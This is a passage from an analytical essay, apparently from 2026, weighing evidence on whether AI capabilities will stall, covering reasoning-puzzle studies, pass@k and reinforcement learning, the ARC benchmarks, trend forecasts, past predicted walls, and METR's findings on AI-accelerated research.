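Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution, and the model solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and about 200 crossings. That puzzle had a four-seat boat, which lets one pair ferry the others across in turn, so adding pairs made it longer but not harder. The model struggled with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat. It had little trouble with the solvable two-seat puzzles,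 including the three-pair one that the Apple team's models had failed.

The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed the problem of length, but the model still became unreliable at about eight disks. When two copies of it took turns, they struggled with as few as four, often moving disks back and forth endlessly. So the collapse in River Crossing came mostly from a faulty test and the particular models, but the failure at the Tower of Hanoi was real, at least for 2025 models that had to write out the moves themselves.

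### Why long puzzles go wrong

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, have an explanation that doesn't involve any collapse of reasoning. At each step, a transformer has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. If it does this slightly inaccurately, the errors add up over a long text, and once the total passes a threshold the model writes a wrong token. In the simplest version of their formula, a task of length c comes out right with probability

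a = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. (The full formula has another parameter, roughly the number of ways in which an answer can go wrong, and this version fixes it at two.) If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for a task of length 50, 63% for length 100 and 11% for length 300. A chart of those numbers would look like a collapse, although the noise rate is the same throughout.

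They tested the full formula on about 200,000 prompts, covering three models and eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi. It fitted well in most cases and failed completely in one. (The paper discloses that Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.) If the explanation is right, the point of collapse should move as developers reduce the noise, and it does seem to move. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models on nine puzzles with graded difficulty. GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable up to the fifth or sixth level on most of them, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically broke down between the first and third levels on the harder kinds of puzzle. These models differ in size, training and computing budget, so the comparison can't show which of these made the difference.

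Newer models still fail if the task is long enough. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, had models reconstruct a hidden logical formula one clause at a time. Each clause is true when three particular inputs out of twelve are all 1. Each example has a label, which is 1 if an odd number of its active clauses are true and 0 otherwise. The model gets the clauses found so far and 32 new examples, and has to name the three inputs in the next clause. To do that, it must work out what the known clauses contribute to each label and cancel it. A random guess is right once in 220 tries. The results for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 were:

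| Known clauses | Sol, no tools | Opus, no tools | Sol, running code | Opus, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 44 of 46 | 49 of 50 |

Cancelling the effect of 127 known clauses on all 32 examples takes about 2,000 small checks, because about half the clauses are active in any example. Few people could do this without pen and paper. The benefit of tools came from running the code. Two small models were allowed to solve one step with a program. When code execution was then switched off, both were close to chance on the next step, even though the working program was still in their context.

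Whether this counts as a limit depends on what counts as the system. Shojaee and colleagues excluded tools because they wanted to study reasoning, which is fair for that purpose. They compare a model with tools to a student who wants to use software in an exam that tests integration by hand. But the claim that AI will hit a wall is about what AI systems can achieve, and the systems that companies sell can run code. Pessimists have a better argument in the many tasks that don't reduce to a short program, and Koplow and colleagues agree that the tools a model needs will depend on the task.

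Running code isn't the only remedy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Every move was a separate request that contained only what the model needed for that move. They repeated each request until one answer was k votes ahead of any other. If a single answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the vote is right with probability

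1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each answer has a 99% chance of being right, a lead of three votes leaves about one chance in a million of a wrong move, and therefore only a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle without an error. A lead of four raises that to about 99%. The formula assumes that errors in repeated answers are independent, so the team also threw out answers with warning signs, such as a faulty format. Small models that didn't write out their reasoning were good enough. However, the researchers had divided the task into steps themselves, so their result shows that models can carry out a very long plan without showing that they can also make one.

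### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reasoning models owe much of their success to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this training gives a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it adds no new abilities, those of the base model (the model before this training) limit what reinforcement learning can achieve.

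They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The choice of k can change which model scores higher. Suppose that before training, a model has a 10% chance per attempt on 80 problems out of 100 and no chance on the other 20. After training, it has a 70% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 42 problems on average and the base model 8. The base model overtakes it at about 14 attempts, and with hundreds of attempts it solves 80 problems while the trained model still solves only 60.

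Yue and colleagues found crossing curves like these in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures, and with several families of models. On the Minerva set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about nine percentage points more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the share the model could solve in 256 attempts. The researchers also read the working to check for lucky guesses, and found at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems that the base model solved in one set. Distillation, which means training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger one, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

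The evidence is good for the training runs they examined, which were small by commercial standards. They explicitly leave open whether much longer training would let a model solve problems that its base model can't. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in May 2025, in "ProRL", that it can. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide mix of mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. Afterwards it solved some tasks that the base model had failed on every attempt. But on some mathematics benchmarks, they too found that the range of problems the model could solve had stayed the same or shrunk.

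Short training might only sharpen abilities a model already has, because the usual algorithms learn by comparing good attempts at a problem with bad ones. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a batch of eight attempts contains no success 99% of the time, and the model learns nothing from such a batch. A curriculum may help, because it starts with easier problems and moves on to harder ones as the success rate rises. The full title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) includes "Beyond the Base Model", which directly contradicts Yue and colleagues. The Apple puzzles are also some evidence against a general ceiling. At medium difficulty, reasoning models solved more of them than their ordinary counterparts did, even when both had the same amount of computing for repeated attempts.

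Even if Yue and colleagues are right about every training run so far, the ceiling they describe applies to a particular base model, which developers can replace with a better one. Pass@k is also a very generous measure of ability. A base model that produces one correct proof in 1,000 attempts is of little use to somebody who can't tell which one is correct, so a model that produces a correct proof in half its attempts is a large improvement, whether or not that counts as a new ability.

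### The ARC tests

Most benchmarks measure things that developers want their models to do. François Chollet, then at Google, designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test an ability he thought models lacked, which was learning a new skill from very little experience. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now owns the tests. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), every version aims to set tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI".

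| Version | Task | People | Models at first | Models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid | About two-thirds to three-quarters on average | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | The same, with several rules that interact | 60% on average | Below 5% | 77.1% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February) |
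| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Explore a small game with no instructions and work out its goal | People can solve every game | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Version 1 of ARC-AGI provides the best example of a failure that did reveal a limit. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o, a vastly more expensive model, scored about 5% in 2024. Scaling up language models that answered immediately was barely helping. In December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76%, and 88% with much more computing power. Chollet had been right that the old method lacked something, but the limit applied to one way of training and using language models, and developers overcame it by changing that method.

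Later versions stayed difficult for less time. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey from March, still puts language models below 20% on version 2 and takes the gap as a sign that broad knowledge and fluid reasoning are separate. But Google had reported 77.1% on that version a month earlier. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), also from March, calls the new version the only general test of its kind that models had not yet saturated. Its score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that solves tasks inefficiently scores low. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

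In September the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to the test and controls what it sees and remembers from one move to the next. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which the foundation uses to compare models from different companies. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI, so the 37-point difference came from elicitation. Better management of the model's notes was enough to remove nearly all the remaining failures, which someone who saw only the lower score might have attributed to a missing ability. It is fair to object that OpenAI's engineers, not the model, designed those features, but even 62.7% is about 125 times the best score in March.

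OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, but the foundation says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. That fits the standard Chollet set in December 2024, that AGI will be here once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. On his view, a high score on one test may show only that a developer trained the model enough on that particular skill, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that training data can expand to target a benchmark. The opposing view is that each version of the test measured something developers hadn't worked on yet, and that the gaps keep closing because nothing fundamental is missing.

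Both views fit the scores so far, but they imply different results on the next test. If Chollet is right, models should again start near zero on a new kind of task that people find easy, whereas if his opponents are right, the newest models should do well on it from the first day. A start near zero would be evidence that models still don't generalise as people do, but only weak evidence of a wall, since models have started near zero three times before and then improved.

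### Failures that got worse with size

Some failures seem to be stronger evidence of a limit because larger models do worse than smaller ones. Researchers collected such cases through a public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, and analysed them in *Inverse Scaling* (2023). One might expect that no amount of scaling could solve these tasks.

The trend often reversed in larger models. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested eleven of the contest's tasks on them, and on six, performance fell with size and then rose. When the prompt included a single worked example, all eleven became U-shaped or flat. One likely cause is that the real task contains an easier one, which medium-sized models do instead. On yes-or-no questions that contain the word "not", for example, a small model answers at random and is right half the time. A medium one uses the relevant facts but answers as if the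 "not" were missing, so it is usually wrong. A large one takes account of both. Someone who tested only the small and medium models would have seen performance fall and wrongly predicted that it would keep falling.

Optimists can make the same mistake. *Inverse Scaling* tested prompt injection, where text in a document tells the model to ignore its user's instructions, and found that performance first improved with model size and then got worse. So a trend across a few model sizes, whether up or down, is a poor guide to how larger models will perform.

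### Failures that remain in 2026

Models still read analogue clocks poorly. Stanford HAI's figure of 50.1% for the best model is far below what most adults would manage, but far above the 13.3% that the best model scored in September 2025 on ClockBench, a test on which people got 89.1%. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that progress has stopped. A lack of suitable training data is a likely cause of the errors, because photographs of clocks in advertisements mostly show ten past ten and captions rarely give the time. Robots' 12% success rate at household tasks is harder to dismiss, because practice with real objects is slow and expensive. It is evidence that robotics has far to go, but nobody has yet shown that more practice wouldn't help.

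A more important failure is in open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two AI papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with GPT-5.6 Sol ended much the same way.

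This experiment is better evidence about research than most benchmarks because it tests the whole job, not only the parts a program can score. It supports the claim that agents in mid-2026 could not reliably do open-ended AI research. But there were only two questions, and the graders had spent months on their own answers, so they may have been hard to satisfy with a different approach. A useful comparison would be how well a team of people new to the question would have done in the same six days. The experiment also tested two models from one period, so it can't show whether models are getting better at this work.

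### An experiment that could show a limit

To support the claim that models of some kind cannot do a task, an experiment would have to rule out the other explanations together. It would need:

1. A sound test. People succeed at it under the same conditions as the models, and every problem has an answer.
2. Scale. Models of one design, spanning perhaps a thousandfold range of training computation, all fail to the same degree.
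3. Training. They still fail after plenty of direct practice on similar problems.
4. Elicitation. They fail with many attempts, long reasoning, good prompts and any tools that the claim covers. Other teams, including some who expect the models to succeed, get the same result.
5. A mechanism. Somebody explains what stops the models, and uses the explanation to predict which other tasks they will fail and which they will pass.

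Improvement is easy to miss when scores are near zero. A rise from 0.1% to 0.4% looks flat on a chart, but it means four times as many successes. A test can also be too small to detect rare successes. A model that fails 300 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 1% (at 95% confidence), and a system that can check its own answers could make good use of that rate.

The mechanism behind a failure matters most, because experiments can only test models that already exist. For example, it took an algebraic proof to show that a single-layer perceptron can't compute "exclusive or". Failed attempts to train one, however many, could not have shown this.

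Of these failures, the one found by Koplow and colleagues comes closest to revealing a limit. The test is sound, chance performance is known, and Raju and Netrapalli offer a possible mechanism. But in Koplow and colleagues' tests, smaller models failed with fewer known clauses than large ones, so the point of failure depends on scale. Nobody has reported training models on the task directly, and letting models use code removes the problem almost entirely. To test for a limit, researchers could train increasingly large models on this task, without tools, and see whether the number of clauses they can handle stops rising.

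## What does the steady flow of research results show?

That experiment would take a long time, and many researchers make forecasts without waiting for one like it. They rely on the field's record. Their argument is an outside view:

1. AI systems have improved every year for a long time.
2. Researchers have got past many obstacles that experts called fundamental.
3. Nobody has demonstrated a barrier ahead.

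So AI will probably go on improving for the next few years.

The argument is compatible with a wall, but it implies that anyone who predicts one needs evidence that outweighs the record. The better the record, the more evidence they need.

### The record in numbers

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best score has risen almost linearly by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. Epoch AI puts the rate for models that don't reason at 6 points a year. One of those first reasoning models, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. The points mean little by themselves, but *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* by the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) cites a rule of thumb from Epoch that METR's time horizon roughly doubles with every five-point gain. By that rule, 14 points a year would multiply the horizon by about seven every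 year.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared the index with three other measures. The index, METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics score had all sped up, and two straight lines fit each best, a shallow one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models. The fourth measure, WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

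Frequent changes in which model ranks first are also commonly cited, but they are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. If several companies had equally good models, they could take turns releasing slightly better ones, and the lead would change often while the best score barely moved. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, and no model since has led for much longer than three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in first place of about seven weeks. In one of these changes, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by 0.3 points, although its score was uncertain by more than a point either way.

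Developers also changed their methods during this period. Until about 2022, most of the gains came from larger models and more text. Developers then trained models on people's ratings of their answers, and from 2024 on problems with checkable solutions. More recently they have given models tools and let them work for hours. GPT-4.5, which set the last record among models that don't reason, scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points below o1's score two months earlier. Because developers kept changing their methods, the straight line since 2024 is good evidence that they can find new ones, but it is no evidence that the current one will keep working.

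### Can results keep coming without progress?

A count of published improvements would be much worse evidence than the index. Researchers publish the changes that worked and mostly discard the rest, so a field can report gains for years without making progress. In 2009, Timothy Armstrong and colleagues checked a decade of papers on how well programs find relevant documents for a query. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, often statistically significant ones, but usually over a weak starting point. The team found little evidence that the technology had improved at all. In 2020, Kevin Musgrave and colleagues got a similar result for metric learning, which trains a neural network to judge how alike two images are. New methods were hardly better than old ones when tested under the same conditions.

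Chance alone can produce some of these gains. Suppose 20 teams each test a change that does nothing, and their scores vary randomly with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the best of the 20 will look about 1.9 points better than before, and its team is the most likely to publish.

Epoch avoids much of this problem by putting all models on one scale. Some selection remains, because a record can only go up and companies tend to hold back disappointing models. But recent scores are uncertain by about three points either way, so noise can't explain a rise of 26 points in 21 months. Training aimed at the benchmarks could explain part of it. Epoch's index also leaves out any task on which every model scores zero, because such a task can't distinguish between models. AI could be at a wall on those tasks while the index rose by 14 points a year.

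### How long do trends last?

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a simple rule that can put a number on the word "probably" in the outside-view argument. Suppose a trend lasts L years in total and we happen to look at it at a random moment, when it is T years old. The fraction of its life that has passed, T/L, is then equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least t more years if L is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/L is at most T/(T + t). The chance that a random number between 0 and 1 falls below some value is that value itself, so

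P(at least t more years) = T/(T + t)

Language models have improved steadily for about seven years, counting from GPT-2 in 2019. One rule puts the chance that a trend which has lasted t years will continue for s more at t/(t + s). That gives 7/10, or 70%, for three more years of improvement and 7/17, or 41%, for ten more. An older rule, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, puts the chance of another success after n successes in a row at (n + 1)/(n + 2). If each year of improvement counts as a success, the chance of three more is 8/9 × 9/10 × 10/11, or 73%.

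This forecast is more modest than those of many optimists. It leaves a 30% chance that the trend ends within three years and a 50% chance that it ends within seven. The trend could end in a slowdown or an acceleration rather than a wall.

The answer also depends on when one thinks the trend began:

| Trend | Age in years | Chance of three more | Chance of ten more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning, since the ImageNet result of 2012 | 14 | 82% | 58% |
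| Language models, since GPT-2 | 7 | 70% | 41% |
| Reasoning models, since September 2024 | 2 | 40% | 17% |

All three rows describe the same companies and much of the same research. Gott's rule gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

The assumption that people ask at a random moment is also doubtful. They ask how long a trend will last once it has become famous, often because they suspect it is faltering. If they ask only in the second half of a trend's life, T/L lies between 0.5 and 1, and the chance of three more years falls from 70% to 40%. If they ask only in the first half, the chance rises to 100%.

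The rule also uses only the trend's age. It gives a 90-year-old a 90% chance of living ten more years, and a 20-year-old only 67%. Nobody would use it for people, because we know how ageing works. We know less about AI, but enough to adjust the rule's estimates. The cost of the largest training runs can't keep growing 3.5-fold a year for long, which should lower the estimated chance that the trend lasts ten more years. The chance that it lasts another year or two should be higher, because companies are already building the data centres for the next generation of models.

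### Five predicted walls

The second premise of the outside-view argument is about obstacles that experts called fundamental. In an early example from 1960, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel published what he called a demonstration that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His evidence was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a short story about a boy who finds his toy box. A reader knows that this pen is a small enclosure because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel argued that no program could choose the right meaning without such knowledge, and that giving a machine an encyclopedia of it was a fantasy. Language models now routinely handle sentences like this, using knowledge they learned from text. Bar-Hillel correctly identified what translation programs lacked, but he was wrong that no machine could get it. Still, the solution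 took more than fifty years, so his conclusion was sound guidance for anyone planning a translation business in 1960.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a broader case in a 1965 report and in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He argued that human skill rests on intuition, a body and a sense of the situation, and that none of these can be written down as rules. He also pointed out how badly computers played chess, but a program called Mac Hack beat him in 1967. He was largely right about the rule-based AI of his day. In a 1992 edition he granted that neural networks escaped part of his criticism, but he doubted that they would generalise as people do without human needs and a human body. Language models generalise widely without either. Robots' poor performance at household tasks fits his account better.

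In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council and found that no part of the field had achieved the impact its researchers promised. He blamed the combinatorial explosion. A program with 30 options at every step has about 600 trillion possible ten-step plans, and no computer could search them all. The government cut its support for AI research at most British universities. Later programs avoided this problem by learning which options were worth examining, which is how AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Lighthill had described the programs of 1973 accurately, and he expected industrial automation and computer models of the brain to progress separately.

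These three men died before GPT-2 was released, but Gary Marcus still defends his 2022 essay. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he says its main claim was that adding data and computation to existing language models would not lead to AGI. He had also called scaling laws only observations that might stop holding. As part of his evidence that others have come to agree, he quotes two remarks from late 2024 in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025). The investor Marc Andreessen spoke of models "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities", and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed that scaling laws were not physical laws. Marcus wrote another essay, *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead*, after the NeurIPS research conference in 2025.

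Marcus has a good case on pure scaling. Progress since 2024 did take a new method, and Epoch's figure of 6 points a year for models without it is less than half the overall rate. But those models are still improving, and the essay's title was about deep learning, which includes reasoning models as well as scaling. Marcus counts DeepSeek-R1 partly in his favour because rules check its answers during training, and he had recommended combining neural networks with rules. That reading is generous, since the finished model writes its answers without those rules.

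Marcus concedes that "In hindsight, I wrote the essay too soon", and that it did not anticipate how well a tool like OpenAI's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, might work. He calls GPT-4, which came out a year after the essay, a huge advance. He says he had been agnostic about how many more such leaps there would be, which makes his forecast hard to prove wrong.

In November 2024 the doubts came from inside the industry. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued and that researchers were "back in the age of wonder and discovery". The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on its predecessors by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Within days, Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quoted both reports and concluded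 that the returns to pre-training were levelling off but that deep learning as a whole was not, because o1 offered another, perhaps expensive, way forward. It also noted that Sutskever's company had much less money than its rivals, which gave him a reason to play down scale.

The reports about Orion seem to have been accurate, but they were a badly misleading forecast for the field. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, the model that scored below o1. A year later, Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) pointed out that the best model METR had tested could handle software tasks about four times as long as o1 could. Epoch AI found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, though on different benchmarks, because those that were informative in 2023 were too easy by 2025. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever repeated that the age of scaling was over. He expected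 existing methods to keep improving, but not to learn as people do.

All five critics identified a real weakness in the methods of their day. The forecasts failed when somebody, often a reader or a headline writer, assumed that later methods would share it. Nobody has scored a representative sample of such predictions, and five famous cases can't show how often they fail, because people remember these cases partly for having failed.

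### Stalls that did happen

Some warnings came true. In 1984, at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned that enthusiasm for AI had got out of hand and that a collapse would follow. The enthusiasm was for expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected by interviewing specialists. One of them, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it tens of millions of dollars a year. By 1987 XCON had more than 6,000 rules, and its engineers had to change about half of them every year. The market for the specialised computers that ran many such programs collapsed in 1987. Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government programme to build machines for this kind of AI, ended in 1992 without reaching its main goals.

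Cyc was the project that came closest to a wall in the strict sense. Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 to give a computer common sense by writing down everything that people take for granted. His team kept adding rules for almost forty years, but the computer never gained common sense, even as the effort and resources grew.

Steady results gave little warning that the boom in expert systems would end. Gott's rule estimates how much longer something will last from how long it has lasted so far. Counting from 1980, when the expert system XCON went into use, the rule would have given the boom in 1985 a 63% chance of lasting three more years, but it lasted about two.

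Historians usually count two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest declined, from about 1974 to 1980 and from about 1987 to 1993. Two winters began in the roughly 58 years when the field was not already in one. That is a rate of 3.4% a year, which implies about a 10% chance of another starting in the next three years. This is an outside view, as are the 30% chance that the trend in language models ends in that time and the 60% chance for reasoning models. The estimates don't measure quite the same thing, since a winter is a fall in funding and computers kept getting better at chess through both. But the gap between 10% and 60% comes almost entirely from the choice of reference class.

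A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten objected to trend forecasts in general because one can always find, after the fact, some metric, group or span of time that a straight line roughly fits. One partial remedy is to choose the class of trends before looking at the answer, and to give several classes some weight instead of arguing for one. Another is to ask what caused each trend in the class to continue or stop, although this reintroduces the inside view.

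### Steady output from rising input

The main objection to the outside-view argument is that a straight line can hide a rising price. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb gave the standard evidence in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020). They split the growth of a technology into two parts:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The density of transistors on computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, growing about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing companies' research spending by the wages of skilled workers. By 2014, each doubling took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means research productivity in chips had halved about every ten years. In the American economy as a whole, it halved about every 13 years.

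A pessimist can take this result to mean that the line was straight only because companies kept hiring, and that it would have bent as soon as they stopped. An optimist can answer that the doublings continued even though research productivity fell for forty years. The pessimist's case is stronger for AI because its costs are rising much faster. An 18-fold rise over four decades is about 7% a year, which a growing industry can afford. The cost of the largest AI training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, so it rises 18-fold in 2.3 years.

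In an account of its own work, Epoch AI similarly says that exponentially larger investments and inputs lead to large advances in AI performance.

A rough calculation suggests that the index would keep rising, but more slowly, if the inputs grew more slowly. Suppose the score rises by a fixed amount each time effective computation, which counts better methods as well as more arithmetic, grows tenfold. Effective computation has recently grown about 15-fold a year while the index has risen 14 points a year, which works out at about 12 points per tenfold increase. If efficiency kept improving threefold a year but chip supply limited the growth of computation to 2.5-fold, the index would rise by about 10 points a year. If companies added no computation, the same efficiency gains would still raise it by about 6.

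The assumption of a fixed gain per tenfold increase comes from a short stretch of data, and the gains in efficiency may depend on new chips. With those caveats, the objection is a good reason to expect a slowdown at some point, but a much weaker reason to expect a wall, which would require computation to stop growing and methods to stop improving at the same time.

### Naam on diminishing returns

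Naam applied this reasoning to AI research itself in two essays, in September and October 2026. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, not a wall. He argues against the idea of runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems and each step takes less time than the last. If he is right, developers can't count on AI to remove the need for ever-rising inputs.

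One of the figures Naam recalls in the October essay comes from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If experiments grow as a power of tokens, those numbers give an exponent of about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments again would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the number of experiments is a poor measure of research. A company with a fixed supply of chips can't run many more experiments however many tokens its agents write, and the extra tokens may have gone into choosing better experiments.

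Naam also compared tests with real work. On research tasks inside OpenAI that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the company's models succeeded without help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes, whereas Epoch's rule of thumb would predict around 11 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks are not alike, which may explain part of the gap.

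His conclusion is that the loop of self-improvement is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. In the simplest model of such a loop, each unit of improvement leads to s further units, and the total is

1 + s + s² + s³ + … = 1/(1 − s)

If s is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A loop that is five to ten times too weak has an s between 0.1 and 0.2, so it would add only 11% to 25% to the progress produced by people and computing power. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes instead that AI software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would make the loop strong enough. Forethought lists a fixed supply of computing power for experiments as a major obstacle, so part of the dispute is over how much research depends on computing power.

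Naam's October essay argues that running more AI agents at once finishes many separate problems sooner but does much less to solve harder ones. In the clearest experiments, he says, the gains shrink with every tenfold increase in agents, or even stop. The models of self-improvement he criticises assume far larger gains. In one, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and in another, doubling the research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. The obvious counterexample is OpenAI's announcement that about 10,000 agents, working for 88 hours, had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Naam replies that we can't tell from the number of agents what the last 9,000 contributed. Nobody has published a run with 1,000 agents for comparison.

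Epoch AI takes a position between the two. It still expects automated research to produce a technological explosion eventually. But forecasts of its timing usually assume that research can absorb any amount of effort at once, and how fast the capacity to absorb effort grows is an open question.

The economics writer Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, calls himself agnostic. He points out that Naam's case rests on many assumptions and doubts that it matters much in practice, since the models are improving so quickly. In an earlier essay against a sudden leap in machine intelligence, Naam used protein folding as an example of a problem too complex for intelligence alone to solve. The writer Gwern cites AlphaFold 2 as a counterexample. In 2020 this DeepMind program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Naam says in the September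 essay that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

The most important reply to him, though not intended as one, is a report METR published on 5 November 2026 after spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress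 in the next 12 months.

METR attached many cautions to these findings. The real acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, the earlier period may have been unusually slow, and METR had little confidence in its conclusion about obstacles. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that this makes the work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

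Anthropic's staff had guessed that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual workers do. In a July note, METR (2026) guessed that researchers' own work would have to go about 3.5 times as fast for research as a whole to go twice as fast. If writing code takes 40% of a researcher's time, for example, and AI makes that part eight times as fast, the whole job goes only about 1.5 times as fast.

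The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the report as evidence that strong diminishing returns have not set in. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, objects that METR ruled out only one alternative explanation, faster growth in training computation. Research agents run on inference computation, which every leading company has greatly expanded. On that reading, Anthropic's acceleration is another case of more input producing more output, and it could continue only as long as the company can keep paying for more computation.

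Mowshowitz concedes that, judging only by released models, one could argue that the pace has not changed, apart from a single jump with Claude Mythos. The acceleration appears clearly only when METR includes Anthropic's unreleased models. If it is real and other companies share it, Epoch's public index should start to climb faster than 14 points a year as these models come out. If Naam is right about the loop, the index should stay near its earlier trend or fall below it, even as the companies spend far more on tokens.

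## Would a plateau be visible in the capability curves?

Checking those predictions requires judging the shape of an unfinished curve, and researchers already disagree about the data so far. METR describes its time horizons (the task lengths at which models succeed half the time) as growing exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. Others interpret the same data as an S-curve, which climbs faster and faster up to an inflection point, then slows and levels off at a ceiling.

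### An S-curve through METR's data
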